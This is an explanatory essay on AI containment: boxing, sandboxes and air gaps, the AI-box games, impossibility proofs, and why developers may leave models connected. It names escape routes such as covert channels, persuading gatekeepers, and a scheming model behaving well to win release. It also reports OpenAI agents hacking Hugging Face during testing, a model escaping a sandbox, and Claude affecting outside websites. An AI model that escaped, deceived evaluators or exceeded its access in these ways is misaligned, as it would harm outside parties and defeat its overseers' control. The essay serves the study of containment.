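# Boxed AI and open, data-driven development: whether containment is still practical

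## What a boxed AI is, and how today's models are trained

A boxed AI is an artificial intelligence system that its developers build and run in isolation, with few, guarded channels to the outside world, to limit what it can reach or affect. Researchers call this practice containment, or boxing. It is meant to let people study or use a system whose behaviour they cannot yet predict, while keeping whatever goes wrong inside the box. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, that containment is difficult because the system may find a way to act on the world or persuade someone to let it out.

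Critics have doubted for decades that any box would hold a very capable system. A newer objection is that no serious project will use a box, since leading developers train their models on text from the internet and give them live tools because that is quicker. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it will no longer let its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, access the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). How far this answers the objection depends on which stage of development the restriction covers and what it still allows.

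### Keeping a model in, keeping intruders out

Containment treats the model itself as a possible source of trouble and limits what it can do to the world beyond its computer. It is easily confused with security against theft, which also involves locked-down computers but is meant to keep outsiders from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* deals with theft and describes measures "to protect sensitive model weights". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also separates the two subjects, covering loss of control in one chapter and security risk management in the next. In August 2026, however, OpenAI used the term "security measures" for containment, listing among its safeguards measures that "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

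Some measures help both to prevent theft of a model's weights and to contain the model. Disconnecting the computer from the network, for example, makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights and for the model to reach other computers. Vetting staff and encrypting stored weights make theft harder but don't restrict a running model that has permission to open connections. If a model copies its own weights to a computer elsewhere, both security and containment have failed.

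### Sandboxes and air gaps

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to stop programs inside it from affecting anything outside. Some sandboxes rely on the operating system, which blocks a program from using any files or other resources that the developer hasn't listed. Others use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside a real computer and keeps the program away from the real hardware. Both types are software, so they have bugs. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) pointed out that people were still finding exploitable flaws in established products of each type.

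An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside. For AI, this would mean physically separating data centres from the internet, as Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* explains. A company can also cut off live internet access by configuring its network to refuse outgoing connections, but the physical link remains, and a configuration mistake can restore access.

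Even a real air gap falls short of what Babcock and colleagues wanted from a container for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across the board). Their container has to:

- block every unintended channel in or out, including radio interference and data left on a disk from an earlier test
- keep logs and debugging information beyond the system's control, so that researchers see what it really computed
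- run checks that shut the system down if it strays
- make each test repeatable
- return the hardware to a clean state afterwards
- stop tests that run side by side from communicating

Cutting the cable helps with the first item but does little about the others. It may not even fully address the first, because staff sometimes create connections to get around a technical problem.

### Where the idea came from

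The problem predates any AI capable enough to need boxing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data back to its owner. He noted that designers of protection systems usually worried about unauthorized access, whereas he was concerned with programs that have legitimate access to data and leak it. The possible leaks he listed include files left behind, the amount on the customer's bill, and what he called covert channels, which are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine, but that another program can observe and decode.

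In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the question to machines more intelligent than people. He was replying to Eric Drexler, who thought humans could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because he thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with advice that set it free.

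In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a game out of his dispute with people who kept telling him they would never open the box. He played the AI over a private text chat, and a sceptic played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. The two talked for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay 10 dollars in the March game and 20 dollars in the July game. The rules he wrote up afterwards barred real-world bribes and verbal tricks. Any release had to be voluntary, and neither player could reveal how the conversation had gone.

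Bloom and Multicore count five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and report that the AI side won many but not all. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage later played both sides, found Yudkowsky's rules inadequate and changed them. It is hard to know how much weight to give the games. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The transcripts are secret, both players were human, and his policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine giving in. The wins do suggest that, for at least some people, a firm resolution to say no is a poor safeguard. The games did not test technical escapes, because the rules excluded them.

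In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle, an AI designed to act on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

Proposals for boxing an AI mostly start from a system that already exists and describe how to contain it. Developers now make models in stages, and they can contain a model at one stage but not at the next.

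### How developers make a model

**Pretraining** is the first and largest training stage. The developer begins with a static corpus, a fixed collection of text and other data, mostly copied from the internet. Programs called crawlers visit websites and save the pages, and they do so before the model that will learn from them is running. The model then learns to predict the corpus one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In symbols, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

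$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. The important thing for containment is that every $x_t$ was on disk before the run started. A bad guess raises $L$ and shifts the weights. It has no effect on which token comes next, and no website or outside program ever receives it. Text enters, the model can reach nothing, and what leaves is a file of weights along with the logs that engineers read.

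tgb (2021), in *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, accordingly described models that learn from a fixed training set as being in a box already, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the example. One commenter replied that boxing hardly meant anything in that case, since GPT-3's training involved no input or output complicated enough to raise a security concern. The exchange is five years old and concerns a much weaker model, but the point follows from the form of the training and still applies to this stage. It also applies to the shorter stage that often comes next, in which the model learns from worked examples that people have written or selected: again a fixed set of text goes in and new weights come out.

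**Reinforcement learning** (RL) is different. An RL environment is a task setting, often with code execution or a browser, in which a model acts and the developer trains it on the resulting score. A typical task might supply a faulty program. The model runs commands, reads the error messages and edits files, and at the end an automatic test suite awards a score. Training adjusts the weights to raise

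$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_n, o_n)\right]$$

where each $a$ is an action by the model, each $o$ is what the environment returns, $R$ is the score for the whole attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many attempts. Here $o_1$ depends on $a_1$, and that is something pretraining lacks. An action has to go somewhere to get a response. If it goes to a program inside a sandbox, its effects stop at the edge of the sandbox, provided that the sandbox works. If it goes to a real website, it lands on somebody else's computer.

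Confining the model to reading would not remove the problem, because a browser fetches a page by sending a request, and the address in that request can contain any text the sender chooses. In his 2002 rules, Yudkowsky wrote that a real AI could obviously escape through "input-only access" to the internet over a connection that can send arbitrary fetch commands.

Tasks, tool results and scores enter an RL run, and new weights and a record of the model's actions leave it. Whether anything else leaves depends on the environment. Consistent with this, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments because those could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

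**Evaluation** uses much the same setup. The developer gives the model test problems, often with tools, and collects scores and transcripts, but doesn't change the weights. The model can access whatever the test environment allows. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and in those the testers want the model to try hard. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that the tests needed to determine whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. OpenAI agents have already hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

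After **release**, customers send the model questions and documents, and it returns answers or takes actions. It can reach whatever customers connect it to, which may be only a chat window or may include a browser, an email account and a company's internal systems. If the developer publishes the weights, others can obtain the whole model, and the developer can no longer contain it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models, partly because a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training. Internal deployment, where a company's own staff use an unreleased model, fits neither description neatly, because the model works on real systems while still unfinished or untested in some respects.

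### Four boundaries

A developer therefore has four separate decisions to make about isolation, and the words "boxed" and "unboxed" blur them together.

| Boundary | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data contain | The corpus includes general web text | The developer removes material that the model should not learn |
| Live access during training | Tools send requests to real websites and services | Tools work only inside a sandbox, on stored material |
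| Live access during evaluation | Test tasks run against real websites and services | Test tasks run against copies or simulations |
| Access after release | Customers connect the model to browsers, accounts and other systems | The model only answers questions, through a guarded channel |

Each boundary can also be partly open, for example to a short list of approved sites. Training and evaluation need separate rows because a developer may treat them differently, even though they use similar machinery. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's position is that the internet is unnecessary for training and for most testing, which leaves open the possibility that some tests need it.

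Suppose a developer's crawler copies every public page of a programming help forum into the static corpus. The first boundary is open, because the model learns from those pages the usual fixes for common errors, the tone of the replies and perhaps the names of the most active members. During RL, the developer gives the model a browser that can load pages only from the stored copy. The model can search, follow links and read threads, but if it tries to post a reply, the request goes to a program on the developer's own machines and never reaches the forum. The second boundary is therefore closed, assuming that the sandbox holds. OpenAI's offline world, a store of indexed and cached web material that its models use in place of the live internet, works the same way on a far larger scale.

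A developer could also do the opposite and remove every trace of the forum from the corpus, then give the model a live browser during RL. The model would start its first task knowing nothing about the forum but could post there within minutes.

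## The case that a box is either useless or leaks

Even if a developer closed all four boundaries, the answers that people built the system to get would still leave the box. An old objection to containment starts from this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first claim that developers won't box their systems anyway, then present this objection, which they describe as the answer they gave fifteen years ago, when sceptics assumed that any sensible developer would box its system.

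The argument has four steps:

1. An AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless. Anyone can make one by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and keeping everybody away.
2. Any output worth having changes the world. People who ask an AI for a cancer treatment intend to give it to patients.
3. People cannot fully check output that exceeds their understanding. The reason to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is to get results that no human could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking its inventions to working out what a machine from an advanced alien race does, when the aliens have a strong incentive to trick you.
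4. Using the output therefore brings back the risk that the box removed.

Their example is an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Her employers hope that through her it will produce some miraculous new technology. To build it, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because if she understood them all, people could have built it without the AI. The AI can therefore act in the physical world through Alice.

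This works even if Alice never unlocks anything. The argument would hold for a gatekeeper whom nobody could persuade to let the AI out, so long as she acts on what it tells her. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that a sufficiently smart AI could talk its way past a gatekeeper, but they complain that people often take the argument to be about manipulation, as in the games that Yudkowsky played in 2002.

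The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view by considering a stricter box. In a 2009 talk he introduced the "leakproof singularity", which would confine runaway growth in machine intelligence to a computer. A blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slow. In a paper published the following year, Chalmers concluded that a leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, restates Chalmers's point from the other direction, arguing that a machine barred from handling any information about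 the real world can't help with any real problem.

If the argument is sound, it applies equally however developers trained the system, whether in a simulation, on a static corpus or with a live browser. A drug design is just as hard to check if the model that produced it was trained on no web pages as if it was trained on all of them.

### How much an answer can carry

The argument does not account for differences in how much information outputs can carry. A channel that can deliver any one of $N$ messages carries $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose an AI may only answer yes or no, and its keepers ask ten questions. Its answers form one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible messages. The keepers could list all 1,024 in advance and decide how to respond to each. At one minute per message, that would take about 17 hours. With twenty questions, there are 1,048,576 possible messages, and the same exercise would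 take about two years of nonstop work.

Suppose the AI delivers a machine design as a one-megabyte file. The file holds about eight million bits, so the number of possible files has about 2.4 million digits. Nobody can check them all beforehand, so someone has to check the file that arrives. Even if the engineers run a thousand independent tests, each of which would reject half of all possible files, they remove only a thousand bits of the AI's freedom to choose and leave it with about 7,999,000.

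That number overstates the danger, since most differences between files that pass would be harmless, such as the order of the parts list. A small number of bits can also understate it. A wrong answer to "Is this vaccine safe for everyone?" is only one bit and could kill a great many people. The keepers can count bits to find out how many options the AI has, but they still have to work out what each option would do.

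The count is also right only if the keepers know about every channel, including Lampson's covert channels. If an observer can tell in which second of a minute each yes or no arrived, each answer can take 120 forms instead of two, and ten answers carry about 69 bits instead of ten. Releasing the answers on a fixed schedule would close that leak.

### What the undecidability theorem proves

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that." The useless-or-leaks argument is of the second kind, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer a mathematical proof.

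They model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that $R(D)$ will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes and correctly determines whether $R(D)$ will harm humans. They prove that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

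The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program $T$ and input $I$, whether $T$ will eventually stop or run forever. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.) Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

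1. It runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, so that this step harms nobody.
2. If that ever finishes, it runs a routine that does harm humans.

HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when $T$ stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

Anyone with a working Harm procedure could use it to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such procedure exists. The paper applies this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program.

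The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is much broader than the theorem. The paper's wording became more careful between the preprint and the journal version. In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues headed the central part "Containment is incomputable". In the journal version, they changed this to "Total Containment Is Incomputable" and added a concession that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

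*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains the main limit of the theorem. The theorem shows that no single procedure works for all programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable. Even Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, grants that people can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program line by line.

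The definition of "containable" also matters, because it requires the gate to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one through. A programmer could write a gate that never opens in one line, and it would stop all harm. A more useful gate would open only for programs it can prove harmless and turn away the rest, including many harmless ones. Turing's result permits both. The theorem rules out a gate that never errs in either direction, so the developer still faces the tradeoff between safety and usefulness that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The theorem also has no bearing on how strong the walls are, so nobody can deduce from it that a particular model will get out of a particular sandbox.

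CSER also objected to the assumption that the AI could simulate any program, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That is true in principle, but it offers little reassurance about systems whose job is to write and run code. CSER itself warned that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk.

Fox disputes the proof on other grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result, which covers properties that depend only on what a program computes. Fox points out that containment can depend on how the program computes it. Two programs might always give identical answers, even though one of them briefly writes a secret into memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other program is contained. Rice's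 theorem doesn't apply under this definition, and Fox regards the question of whether containment is decidable as open. He accepts that the original conclusion follows if containment means only that a program's output does no harm. He still suspects that the stricter version is undecidable too, and gives the AI-box games as a reason, but a gatekeeper's weakness under pressure is not evidence about what an algorithm can decide.

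Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more constructive response in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They note that a typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so a single pass through it always ends. If its input is $L$ bits long, someone could in theory try all $2^L$ inputs and check every output. When $L = 1{,}000$, the number of inputs has about 300 digits, so the problem is decidable but trying every input is infeasible. Putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, removes the guarantee that it will stop. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

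Melo and colleagues address the familiar objection that a theorem about machines with unlimited memory does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. They reply that checking a finite computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by an even bigger one.

Their practical suggestion is to filter the model's output instead of trying to predict the model's behavior. Once the model has halted, a second program, which they call a judge function, examines the output. If the judge rejects it, a harmless dummy answer is sent out instead. Every answer that leaves the box is therefore one the judge accepts, regardless of how the model behaves. They acknowledge that somebody has to write the judge. Nobody knows how to do that for a design that no human understands, so the earlier objection that people cannot check such output still applies.

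### Answers that people can check

For some questions, though, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Suppose someone asks the AI for the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding that factor may be beyond every existing computer, but checking it takes one division and a standard test for primes. Only one answer is right, so if a filter rejects everything else, the AI can only give that number or give nothing. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, even though the answer is about a thousand bits long.

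paulfchristiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, applied the same idea to mathematical proofs. The keepers ask narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a proof of a certain length and whether it begins with a 0, and build the proof up from the replies. The simple version needs two questions for each bit, so a proof of a million bits takes about two million. With tricks from complexity theory, around 80 questions are enough for a proof of length a trillion. The last reply in that version is a whole message, and it is safe only if the keepers can guarantee that the AI knows of just one message that would pass the filter.

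A later post, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, puts the idea to a more ambitious use. It suggests that people might use a boxed AI to perform a pivotal act, a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The AI would solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted checker questions a powerful prover and almost never accepts a false claim. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because if the box outputs only a 1 for a correct proof and a 0 otherwise, people learn little more than whether a problem has a solution.

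In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky treats such a system as the last in a long series of increasingly limited proposals. He imagines a conversation that begins with a proposal for an AI that only answers questions. The reply is that this AI would be safe only to the extent that its builders could give it a stable goal of doing nothing else. The conversation ends with a proposal for an oracle that determines what follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

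These proposals refute the strict claim that a box must either be useless or leak, because a verified proof has some value and the keepers get it without trusting the prover. The main disagreement is over how far the proposals extend beyond mathematics. A program with a complete formal specification can be checked almost like a theorem, but a drug cannot, because a trial measures only the effects that somebody thought to look for. The filter also checks only whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer can still be dangerous, so people have to judge whether they should ask the question. For example, a fast method for factoring large numbers would pass every mathematical check and break much of the encryption that protects online banking.

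### A limited system for a limited time

The argument is about superintelligence, and it is weaker for less capable systems. If experts in a field can follow everything a model produces in that field, they can check it. Chalmers thought that a vastly superhuman AI that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would, but that the prospects for containment were better in the early stages. He also thought that keeping the first such systems in even an imperfect simulated world was almost certainly safer than giving them physical bodies.

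How long the box has to hold also matters. A developer that uses a box only to test a new model needs it to hold until the test is over and the machine is off. Alice is in a worse position because she has to keep acting on the AI's advice for as long as she wants the technology.

However, a test also has an output, even if it is only a pass or fail. If the model passes, the developer gives it more access, so that single bit may be worth more to a scheming system than any design it could send out. Chalmers saw that a system that understood its observers could behave in whatever way would get them to release it. Even if the box holds throughout the test, the developer still doesn't know whether the good behaviour will continue afterwards. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricting what an AI can do is at best a temporary measure, and he counts that against it as a solution. Chalmers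 thought a temporary measure was worth having because it gave people time to study the system before they decided how much access to allow.

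## The case that developers will not use a box because open data and live tools are faster

A temporary box gives developers more time only if they use it. Yudkowsky and Soares open *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* with the answer "They won't." They think AI companies are working so hard to connect their systems to the internet that the idea of a company boxing one now seems quaint.

This objection could succeed even if boxes worked perfectly. The full argument has six steps:

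1. Text from the internet already exists, and collecting it costs far less than paying people to write text to order.
2. Real websites and software are ready-made places to train a model that acts, whereas somebody has to build a closed substitute.
3. Products with access to the internet and to customers' accounts earn more than isolated ones.
4. A serious project has competitors, so it takes the faster and more profitable route.
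5. Serious projects will therefore choose open data and live tools.
6. A safety plan that assumes a box therefore describes no real project.

### Who made the argument first

Part of this case dates back to at least 2016, when Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, drawing on an earlier paper with Roman Yampolskiy, that confinement depends on the builders of an AI wanting to keep it confined. A company that puts an AI in charge of its business can cut costs and act faster, and its rivals then have to give their own AIs similar freedom or fall behind. Sotala thought established companies might hold back because a malfunction could cost them a great deal, but that this would give startups an opportunity. The risk of heavy losses also does not always deter companies. Sotala's example was algorithmic trading, where firms trust machines with enormous sums even though a software glitch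 lost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

Sotala also observed that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards at the time and that many of their systems were connected directly to the internet. He attributed this to the researchers' reasonable belief that their systems were nowhere near general intelligence, not to haste or profit. He hoped they would add safeguards as their systems got closer to it.

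*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (Beren, 2023), a short post from 15 February, appears to be the earliest clear statement of the whole argument. Beren had been more optimistic about boxing than most people on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, and still had no technical objection to it. In Beren's view, a developer could combine independent safeguards, and an AI that knew little about them would struggle to defeat them all.

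Developers' behavior changed Beren's mind. Microsoft and OpenAI had just put what appeared to be GPT-4 into the Bing search engine with direct internet access. Langchain, a software library, made it easy for anyone who could afford a few graphics processors to give an open-source model similar tools. Companies were already racing each other, and open-source developers were at most a year or two behind. Beren concluded that developers would connect the first AGIs to the internet immediately, and would probably let them send arbitrary requests even during training.

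### Text that costs almost nothing

Beren gave no prices, but Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, worked some out. They wanted to know what the authors of web text might be owed, so they estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They kept their assumptions deliberately low. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, that comes to

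$$\frac{3.85}{1{,}800} \approx 0.0021 \text{ dollars per word},$$

or about $2.1 billion for a trillion words. The same rate values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition really cost $32 million before printing.

Even at this rate, the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Of the ten companies whose finances Kandpal and Raffel checked, three would have had to spend more than a year's revenue on text. Developers have instead taken most of their text from the public web and paid almost nothing for it.

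Today's corpora are probably larger, but developers disclose little about them. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training datasets double in size every eight months. OpenAI did not disclose the training data for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

A box would cost less than the price gap between web text and commissioned text suggests. A developer who wants a model to know less can start with free text and delete some of it, instead of commissioning trillions of words. A developer who doesn't mind what the model knows can collect text from the whole web, carry the disks into an air-gapped building and train there. The low price of web text is a reason to train on it, but not to give the model a live connection. However, a model that has read the web may be harder to contain later.

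### Real websites as places to train

A live connection saves developers work during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model is learning to book train tickets. A real booking site already has timetables, a payment page, error messages and a layout that changes without notice, and someone else pays to maintain it. A developer who wants a closed copy has to save the pages, write software that responds when the model presses "buy", and update both whenever the real site changes. The developer also has to do this for many other sites.

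OpenAI accepts part of this point. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company considers internet access useful for teaching models to browse, even though it has now withdrawn that access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reported another difficulty, described by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer on X in September 2026 in response to people who wanted OpenAI to unplug its models. The engineer said that training environments are harder to secure because training uses many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments.

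Jacob Cannell has proposed training and testing AI agents in a simbox, a simulated world that holds no knowledge of ours. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, simboxes may also be unable to compete, because developers who take other approaches keep finding and creating new environments.

But some closed environments are becoming cheap. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, described OSGym, a system that lets models practise on copies of a computer's operating system. Its creators reported that it can run more than 1,000 copies at once, even on a tight academic budget, for tasks that include web browsing, document editing and programming. OSGym resets each copy to its starting state before a new task. The copies don't include the web, so a developer would still need stored or simulated sites to train a model to browse. But for programming or editing documents, much of what the model needs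 is already on the machine.

Outsiders have found it hard to learn how often developers chose live websites for training. The forum post *how much do frontier llms code and browse while in training* asked about this. The poster knew that developers could host web pages offline, but not whether all of them did.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs do not get internet access while training, although the computers that train them are online, which complicates their own case. If that was right, companies had already given up the convenience of live websites during training, and the prediction that they would always choose live tools had failed before OpenAI announced anything.

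But their statement was too general. WebGPT, a research system that OpenAI presented in 2021, used the live web during training. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "removed live internet access for all frontier models during training", in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. This implies that at least one model had had such access. Beren's forecast about live requests during training was therefore correct for at least one leading company, for a time.

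### From WebGPT to agents that use apps

Web access for language models went from a research experiment to a consumer product in about 15 months. WebGPT, the experiment, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and reading what it found. The new Bing arrived in February 2023, and in March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha. Campbell reported that OpenAI now designs many of its models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and operate apps for their users.

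Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers connect AI to the outside world because an AI with access to the web and a customer's email can generate more profit. They cite Microsoft and Apple, whose software and devices come with AI that has access to people's emails, photos and calendars. They also note that smaller developers tend to connect each new model to every tool they can find as soon as the model is available.

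They offer no figures comparing the revenue of connected and isolated products. For agents, the advantage of being connected is clear enough without them, since nobody would pay for a travel agent that can't reach a booking site. The advantage is less obvious for a model that drafts letters or proves theorems.

Customers pay for what a product can access after release. A company can train a browsing agent on stored pages and then sell it with a live browser. The profit motive therefore makes companies very unlikely to box their finished products, but it gives them much less reason to leave training open. Yudkowsky and Soares move between training and release without distinguishing them, and so does Beren, who treats a connected search engine as a sign of how developers will train an AGI.

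### Did safety advocates give up too early?

Some people blamed the safety community for the lack of boxes. In 2023, a commenter on *gpt 4 plugs in*, a LessWrong post about the ChatGPT plugins, sarcastically summarized the debate. In this account, Yudkowsky persuaded technologists that a box would not contain an AI, so they decided not to bother with one, and safety advocates were then shocked when companies connected their models to the internet. The commenter wondered whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed the new Bing and the plugins by a year or two, but admitted that nobody could know.

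Another participant described a compromise they had proposed the year before. A developer would train a model on data with no information about humans or computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell the art and games it made after checking them for hidden dangers. Safety advocates had replied that this might gain a little time but would not work for the most intelligent systems. A few months later, the participant said, the advocates began to think it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

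A third participant thought that safety advocates had failed badly by not promoting boxing, but added that OpenAI and other companies would probably have resisted it anyway, because they wanted as much capability as they could get. A campaign might have worked if companies left their models unboxed because nobody asked them to do otherwise, but if they did it because openness benefited them, a campaign would have had to reduce that benefit.

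There is some evidence that LessWrong discouraged the idea. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, an early proposal to raise AIs in a simulated world that they take to be real, had a hostile reception. One commenter called it one of the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI" and compared it to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Another liked the sandbox as an additional measure but would not have considered it safe. Beren reported being more optimistic than the LessWrong norm, which also suggests that scepticism was usual there.

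But some researchers had not given up on boxing. Babcock and colleagues set out requirements for a container in 2016. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, acknowledged boxing's reputation as a low-quality solution but still combined all the known ideas for it into one model, because a box could stop some treacherous AIs if developers used it alongside other measures. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* proposed training an AGI inside a box from the start. It defined a box as a collection of failsafes, so an AI with unrestricted internet access is in a "trivial box" with none. Under that definition, developers have to decide how many failsafes to use, and some may be worth using on today's models even if no number would hold a superintelligence.

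These were proposals to other researchers, and companies could easily ignore them. They show that some people did defend boxing, but they don't answer the commenter's main complaint, which was about the lack of pressure on companies. The commenter also assumes that companies would have listened, but the exchange contains no evidence of this. OpenAI says it changed course in 2026 after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a later escape from the offline world, which led it to pause frontier training.

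### What a developer's choice reveals

A developer's choice to leave its models connected is evidence about how it weighs costs and risks. Containment cost is the money, delay and lost capability that isolation imposes on a developer. Call its value in dollars $K$. Let $H$ be the developer's loss if a model causes a serious incident, and let $p_{\text{live}}$ and $p_{\text{box}}$ be the developer's estimates of the chance of an incident with and without live access. A developer that cares only about its own balance sheet will choose the box when

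$$K < (p_{\text{live}} - p_{\text{box}})\,H.$$

Suppose isolation would cost a developer $50 million and an incident would cost it $1 billion. If the developer puts the chance of an incident at 2% with live access and 0.5% without, the box would save an expected $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer stays online. After an incident at a rival company, the developer might raise those estimates to 10% and 2%. The box would then save an expected $80 million, and the developer would choose it. It would also choose the box at its original estimates if cheaper training environments cut the cost of isolation to $10 million.

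In the first case, an observer who sees the developer online can infer that the drawbacks of a box seemed to outweigh its benefits at the time. It would be a mistake to infer that the box was impossible to build, or that the developer would still refuse it if the trade-off changed. The argument's conclusion that a plan with a box "describes no real project" depends on that mistake, because it treats a decision made under one set of conditions as permanent.

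The developer's calculation can also leave out most of the harm. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim bears part of the damage, and $H$ includes that part only if a court, a regulator or public opinion holds the developer responsible. Expediency can therefore explain why a developer declines a box even when society as a whole would be much better off with it. A government can change that calculation. IANS reports that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems after unintended actions by Anthropic's Claude affected outside organisations, including some US government websites.

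How much a box would hinder developers also depends on the kind of box. InfoCom cites a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, to *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively mean moving the research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI's offline world is much less drastic, since it lets the researchers stay where they are. The expediency argument is most convincing against Adler's kind of box and weaker against one that blocks only the model's own requests.

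Adler also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that isolated its models when its rivals did not. Much of the burden is delay, which hurts a company most when its rivals keep working at full speed. If they all had to isolate their models, each would still pay for the engineering, but none would fall behind the others because of it.

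## The case that containment still works under limited conditions

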